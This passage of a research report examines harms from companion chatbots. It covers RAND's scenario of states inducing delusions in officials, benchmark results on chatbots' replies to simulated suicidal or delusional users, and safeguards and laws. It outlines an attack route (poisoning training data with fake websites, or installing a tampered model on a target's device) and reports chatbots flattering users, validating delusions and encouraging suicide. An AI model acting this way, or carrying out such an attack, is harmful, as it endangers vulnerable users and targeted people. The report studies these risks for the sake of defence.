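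In that case, the strangers used the chatbots. The victim didn't have to use one, so she couldn't have protected herself by choosing a safer app. The harassment experts in the workshops by Kelley and colleagues saw a similar change in attacks with AI-generated images, which once required skill and now affect schoolteachers and pupils as well as celebrities.

### RAND's analysis of attacks by states

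A state might want to make a particular official act on false beliefs. *Manipulating Minds* (Treyger, Matveyenko and Ayer, 2025), written for the US security research organisation RAND, examines whether an adversary could use chatbots to cause or worsen delusions, either across a population or in selected people.

RAND's *Manipulating Minds* starts from 49 documented cases in which people lost touch with reality after long conversations with chatbots. About half had earlier mental health conditions, according to Kiplinger's *A Scary Emerging AI Threat*. According to RAND's own summary, most had earlier conditions or delusions, a broader category. In that summary, RAND describes the evidence as "sparse and uneven" and the loop between sycophancy and a user's vulnerabilities as a hypothesis.

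RAND judges that accidental reinforcement of delusions is likely to remain limited in scale and unlikely to be concentrated among people who matter to national security. It is more concerned that an adversary, or a future AI with hostile aims of its own, could deliberately target selected individuals or groups. HSToday outlines one such attack, in which an adversary would isolate an intelligence officer socially, fill the officer's social media with conspiracy theories and subtle propaganda, and encourage increasingly addictive use of AI.

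RAND's summary describes plausible scenarios and doesn't report that any state has tried this. Kiplinger goes further, stating that adversaries such as China or Russia "will weaponize" AI in this way. The plan would have to succeed at several steps, and the evidence is much better for some steps than for others.

Kiplinger describes two ways an adversary could reach a target through a chatbot. The adversary could publish hundreds of fake websites in the hope that developers will train a model on them, or could hack the target's device and install a tampered model. The first method would affect everyone who used the model, so others would have many chances to notice. The second is more precise, but an adversary who controls an officer's device can already steal what is on it. Inducing a delusion would be worth the extra trouble only if the aim were to disable or discredit the officer, or to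 make them do something.

**Building a chatbot that feeds delusions** is probably the easiest step. Kirk and colleagues made a model much more sycophantic without intending to. A state with its own copy of a model could train it to affirm whatever the target feared.

**Finding someone susceptible.** Documented cases are a poor guide to how an average official would respond, because they include only people who became unwell. Torous and two co-authors classify such cases by whether the chatbot was the catalyst, amplifier, co-author or object of the delusion (described in Harvard, 2026). To make a healthy person delusional, an adversary would need the chatbot to be a catalyst, which was rare in the Vanderbilt records.

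An attack on any member of a group is more likely to succeed than an attack on one chosen person. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an attempt has a 1% chance of working on each target. An adversary who needs one particular officer will almost certainly fail. One who would be satisfied with any of 50 officers has a chance of

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 40%.

This assumes that the attempts are independent and that nobody detects the early ones. Each extra target makes detection more likely. Leaked chat records could improve an attacker's odds by showing which officials were sleepless, isolated or already suspicious of their colleagues.

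Nobody has shown that a third party can deliberately induce a delusion through a chatbot. No ethical experiment could try it, and the published cases mostly involve people who brought their own ideas to a chatbot. Agreement strengthens whatever the user already suspects, so sycophancy alone wouldn't let an adversary choose the belief. In the experiments with hidden incentives, people preferred a bad option in a hypothetical quarrel, which is a much smaller effect than a fixed false belief that survives contrary evidence. An adversary might more realistically aim to make someone already close to a delusion worse.

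RAND also considers it difficult to turn a user's delusional belief into action that helps an adversary. According to Kiplinger, social isolation and stopping medication are more common consequences than violence. HSToday gives the example of a 19-year-old who broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow in 2021, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth. When he told his chatbot that he was an assassin, it replied, "I'm impressed". The chatbot encouraged a dangerous man, but no adversary had chosen him or his target. An official who became delusional might behave unpredictably, and could be as likely to alarm colleagues as to do what the adversary wanted.

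**Avoiding detection.** RAND expects leading AI companies to spot such campaigns quickly. That is reasonable for attacks through the companies' own services, where they can see the conversations. If the tampered model runs on the official's own device, the companies can't see the conversations, so the official's employer, colleagues or family would have to notice the change.

RAND's relative ranking is therefore sensible, because mass delusion would require success with many people who aren't susceptible, while harm to one well-placed person could be serious. But that doesn't make such an attack likely, and there is no direct evidence that an attacker could deliberately cause a delusion, which is the hardest step. A state that obtained an official's intimate chat records could try blackmail instead, which would also work on people in good mental health.

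## Safeguards and the evidence that they work

After lawsuits and reports of harm, companies changed how their models reply and added features such as break reminders, and governments passed laws. Researchers have tested the models' replies far more than the features or the laws, and almost none of the tests measure whether users end up better off.

### Testing chatbots with simulated people in crisis

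Testing chatbots on suicidal people would be unethical, so researchers usually have a language model play the user. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of this type called MIRROR-Eval. Most of the team works for Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency. They wrote six characters, including teenagers, a middle-aged man and an elderly widow. Each character had two versions, one with suicidal thoughts and one already making plans, which calls for a different clinical response.

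A Google model, Gemma 3, wrote the characters' messages in conversations of 20 turns. The team tested Replika, three Character.AI characters and four general assistants, with ten conversations for each combination of chatbot, character and stage:

8 × 6 × 2 × 10 = 960 conversations.

GPT-5.4 then rated the transcripts on how much danger the user seemed to be in, whether the chatbot recognised this, and whether each reply showed any of nine harmful behaviours (such as validating harmful beliefs) or seven protective ones (such as giving crisis resources).

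| Chatbot | Conversations with at least five instances of harmful behaviour |
|---|---|
| Character.AI "Therapist" | 92.5% |
| Character.AI "Bully Cheerleader" | 86.7% |
| Character.AI "Best Friend" | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

Even GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 showed at least one harmful behaviour in nearly half of their conversations. When users moved from suicidal thoughts to plans, GPT-5.5's average number of instances of harmful behaviour fell from 3.0 to 1.3, while Replika's rose from 6 to 18. In 71% of the planning conversations, the companion apps glorified, normalised or encouraged suicide, or gave information about methods.

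Grok detected the risk in 85% of its conversations but still often replied harmfully, so it would have scored well on a test that measured only detection.

The exact percentages are less certain than the overall ranking. Six experts reviewed the definitions of the behaviours, but not how accurately GPT-5.4 applied them. Only four of the six agreed with the definition of "substituting professional care", the behaviour that increased most in the companion apps when users began planning. The team revised its definitions after this feedback. GPT-5.4 might also favour a model from its own developer, OpenAI. These problems could affect the small gap between GPT-5.5 and Claude, but are unlikely to explain the gap between 10% and 90%.

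Having clinicians label every reply might not establish whether a safeguard works. *DistressBench* (2026), a benchmark of 718 simulated exchanges about suicide and self-harm, reports that clinicians' safety labels for individual turns were unreliable. Its ranking of models was also sensitive to the length of their replies.

These benchmarks test how operators' models treat a user in distress when no third party is involved. A fraudster can choose a model with weak safeguards or retrain one to remove them. Safer models could offer some protection when an outsider plants an instruction in a mainstream assistant, but a test of this would have to include planted instructions.

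### What tests of single replies miss

*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models for harm that builds up over a conversation. Each model received the same 30 messages, one for each day of an imaginary month, from a fictional man who was stressed, isolated and short of sleep, and who gradually became psychotic.

Claude Haiku 4.5 treated the situation as a possible mental health problem by day 3, and advised him to limit or stop using the chatbot on 28 of the 30 days. The researchers considered this premature. Both versions of GPT-5.1 eventually identified the problem but never advised him to step away. Four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, never identified it. The researchers ran only one conversation with each model, and companies have since released newer models.

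Researchers disagree about whether long conversations always weaken safeguards. Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, gave five models up to 116 turns of an earlier conversation in which a chatbot had encouraged a fictional user to believe he lived in a simulation. The models then answered messages such as a proposal to stop taking psychiatric medication. Human raters scored the risk of each reply from 0 to 3. GPT-4o's average rose from 0.77 with no earlier conversation to 2.12 with all of it. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 averaged 0.26 and 0.12, and intervened more as the conversation grew longer.

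*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used real chat logs from 18 of the 19 people in the earlier Stanford study of delusions. At each point in a conversation, a model wrote its own reply to the user's message, and GPT-5.1 judged it. GPT-5.4 showed delusion-related behaviours, such as endorsing a false belief, in 15.6% of its replies, compared with 50.3% for GPT-4o and 64.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But adding 100 earlier messages to the conversation history raised GPT-5.4's rate by about four percentage points, even after the researchers adjusted for how often the original chatbot had already behaved this way.

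The difference may lie in the conversations. Nicholls and colleagues' fictional user became steadily and obviously more deluded, so a longer history gave a cautious model more evidence that something was wrong. Real conversations are less orderly, and the warning signs may be scattered among ordinary messages. Replaying old logs is also limited because the user's next message never responds to what the new model wrote. If the chatbot had challenged the user early on, the user might never have sent the later messages.

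Newer models were worse in some respects. Claude Opus 4.7 showed relationship-related behaviours, such as expressing affection, in 27.0% of its replies, twice the rate of the smaller and older Haiku 4.5. Still, the large gaps between models released within weeks of each other suggest that developers can do much to reduce the risk. Luke Nicholls told 404 Media that some companies aren't making time for this work because of pressure to release models quickly (*Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety*).

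One possible remedy is software that checks for signs of delusion before the model replies. *AI Psychosis* (2026) reports that adjusting replies to a running score of delusional language in the user's messages substantially weakened the escalation. Such a system could mistake ordinary unhappiness for illness. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) addresses this risk by pairing each deluded simulated user with one who is equally distressed but not deluded.

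### OpenAI's improvements and who measured them

OpenAI measured most of its October 2025 improvements itself. On its automated test of difficult mental health conversations, the share of acceptable replies rose from 27% with the previous GPT-5 to 92% with the updated version. Unacceptable replies therefore fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of

(73 − 8) / 73 ≈ 89%.

Clinicians who rated replies to difficult mental health conversations found a smaller improvement, with 39% fewer undesirable replies than from GPT-4o. The two results don't contradict each other, because the comparisons used different older models. The clinicians' figure depends less on OpenAI's own software, but the clinicians belonged to a network that OpenAI had assembled.

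Outside researchers have confirmed part of the improvement. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had research assistants paste a simulated user's messages into ChatGPT by hand and grade the replies. GPT-4o showed three times as much harmful behaviour as GPT-5, though GPT-5 still flattered users and rarely challenged them. Nicholls and colleagues' low risk score for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released after the October update, also supports the company's account.

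Kirgis's team tested ChatGPT through its ordinary website because most researchers test models through an API, a connection meant for programmers, and models can behave very differently on the two. GPT-4o referred users to help 40 times as often on the website as through the API. One API model's behaviour also reversed between tests two months apart. A good test result may therefore not describe the product people use, or may soon be out of date.

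In May 2026, OpenAI added "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of danger that ChatGPT can use in later conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe replies in its tests of long conversations about suicide and self-harm "improved by 50%". The announcement gives no starting rate, so a 50% relative improvement could mean a rise from 60% to 90% or from 20% to 30%, and the second would still leave most replies unsafe.

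### Reminders, age checks and other product features

ChatGPT shows break reminders during long sessions, and several laws now require them. No published trial appears to show that they improve sleep or mood. A reminder every three hours would never reach someone who talks to a companion for two hours each night. An operator could test reminders by randomly varying when they appear and asking users about their sleep.

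**Age checks and limits for minors.** Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors works only if the company can tell which users are minors. In mid-2026, months after the ban, MIRROR-Eval's simulated teenagers still had 20-turn conversations with Character.AI characters, so the app evidently treated the testers' accounts as adults' accounts. Even a perfect age check wouldn't show whether teenagers were better off without the characters or had just moved to another app.

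**Parental controls.** Parents can link their ChatGPT account to their teenager's, set hours when the teenager can't use ChatGPT, and receive an alert if OpenAI detects signs of serious distress. A teenager could avoid these controls by using another account. An alert could save a life, but it could also endanger a teenager who had told ChatGPT about an abusive parent.

**Crisis referral.** In MIRROR-Eval, the crisis referral rate was 5.4% for companion apps and 82.9% for general assistants. Companion operators could raise their rate quickly, but it is unclear how many users would act on a referral.

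**Memory controls.** Letting users view and delete what a chatbot has stored is the feature most likely to help against a third party trying to exploit them. A user could find an instruction that a marketer had planted, or notice that a partner had changed the settings. But few users may check, and a partner with the password could change the settings back. Turning memory off would leave less for an intruder to read, but it could also prevent the chatbot from connecting warning signs across conversations.

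The other features mainly restrain the operator. Session limits might slow an outsider who had taken over a companion, but they wouldn't affect a fraudster who runs his own chatbot.

### Telling users that they are talking to a machine

Many rules require chatbots to disclose that they are not human. One objection is that disclosure adds little for people who use companion apps, because they already know this. Krook (2025) argues in *Manipulation and the AI Act* that users can form close emotional bonds with a chatbot despite knowing what it is, and cites evidence that labels may even deepen their trust. In the warning-label experiment by Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, the warnings didn't detectably reduce the chatbot's influence, which partly supports the objection.

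Disclosure could still help young children, people who are confused and users whose companion insists that it is human. It would probably help most in romance fraud, where victims believe they have met a person, as nearly all participants in the WhatsApp experiment did. But fraudsters rely on that belief, so they won't obey a disclosure law.

### What the laws require

| Place | Key dates | Main duties or limits |
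|---|---|---|
| California | First law in force January 2026; Adam's Law signed September 2026 | Procedures for suicidal users; reminders every three hours for known minors; wider protections for children under Adam's Law |
| New York | In force November 2025 | Detect signs of suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services; disclose that the companion isn't human at the start and every three hours |
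| Illinois | In force August 2025 | No therapy by AI; licensed therapists may use AI for administrative tasks |
| European Union | Ban in force February 2025 | No manipulative or deceptive techniques that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm |
| China | Draft published December 2025 | Human takeover when a user mentions suicide; reminders after two hours; no obstructing users who want to leave |
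| United Kingdom | Plan announced February 2026 | Extend the Online Safety Act's duties on illegal content to all AI chatbots |

California has gone further than the other US states in the table to protect children. Operators must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). The September laws also limit chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). Giving everyone these protections would let operators avoid collecting proof of age, but adults would face restrictions designed for children.

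Illinois's law bars companies from selling a chatbot as a therapist, but it may not cover a companion sold as a friend, even if people use it as a therapist.

The European ban is the broadest in principle and perhaps the hardest to apply. Suppose a companion chatbot persuades a lonely man not to visit his sister, week after week. A regulator would have to show that the chatbot used a manipulative or deceptive technique, that this seriously impaired his ability to make an informed decision, that he would otherwise have decided differently, and that significant harm resulted or was likely. Each missed visit is a small matter. Krook acknowledges that the law covers harm that builds up over time, but doubts that it will prevent harm from long conversations that each seem insignificant.

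The Chinese draft deals more directly with the farewell tactics that De Freitas and colleagues found, because it would forbid a companion from obstructing a user who wants to leave. A regulator could check compliance by saying goodbye to the app many times, without having to prove that anyone became unhappy.

Most of these duties fall on operators. The European ban also covers people who use a manipulative AI system, so it could apply to a fraudster, but a regulator would have to find the fraudster first. The British plan could lead operators to remove some illegal material regardless of who planted it, but it wouldn't cover a companion that slowly isolates someone through lawful messages alone. Existing laws on fraud, hacking and stalking, and ordinary security measures such as protecting stored chats, are therefore likely to matter more against third parties.

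### What safeguards can cost users

A safeguard can take away support that someone depends on. The studies of changes to companion apps found that users often became distressed when an operator removed a feature or shut down an app. The loss could be worst for people with nobody else to talk to.

Refusing to continue a conversation can also be risky. Morrin and colleagues compare an abrupt refusal to a therapist walking out when the conversation becomes difficult. They cite research linking early or imposed endings in psychotherapy with worse outcomes, and findings that callers to crisis lines often improve while they stay in contact. This is a reason for a chatbot to keep talking and help the user reach a person, even as it refuses to give dangerous information, though it doesn't prove that a chatbot's refusal does harm.

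Safeguards can also reduce privacy. Age checks may require identity documents or facial scans, and safety summaries record some of the most sensitive things a person has typed. OpenAI says it keeps the summaries only for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. A blackmailer could exploit such records, and companion apps have often protected their data badly. If a human took over a conversation, a stranger would read it, and that prospect might discourage some people from mentioning suicide.

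Intervening too readily would interrupt many people who are in no danger. In the donated chats that Nguyen and colleagues studied, signs of overreliance were much more common than visible harm. If software had interrupted every conversation with such a sign, at least 60 of the 72 interruptions would have involved no visible harm. The researchers favour responses that become stronger as signs recur and combine. An operator might first suggest calling a friend, and intervene more firmly only if the person seemed increasingly distressed and isolated. Current open models could detect 12 of the 14 signs satisfactorily, though results are less certain for signs that appeared in only a few users.

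No one yet knows whether this would help people more than a fixed limit. Morrin and colleagues propose supervised experiments that compare ways of ending a conversation and track what happens to users afterwards, including how well they sleep and whether they seek help.
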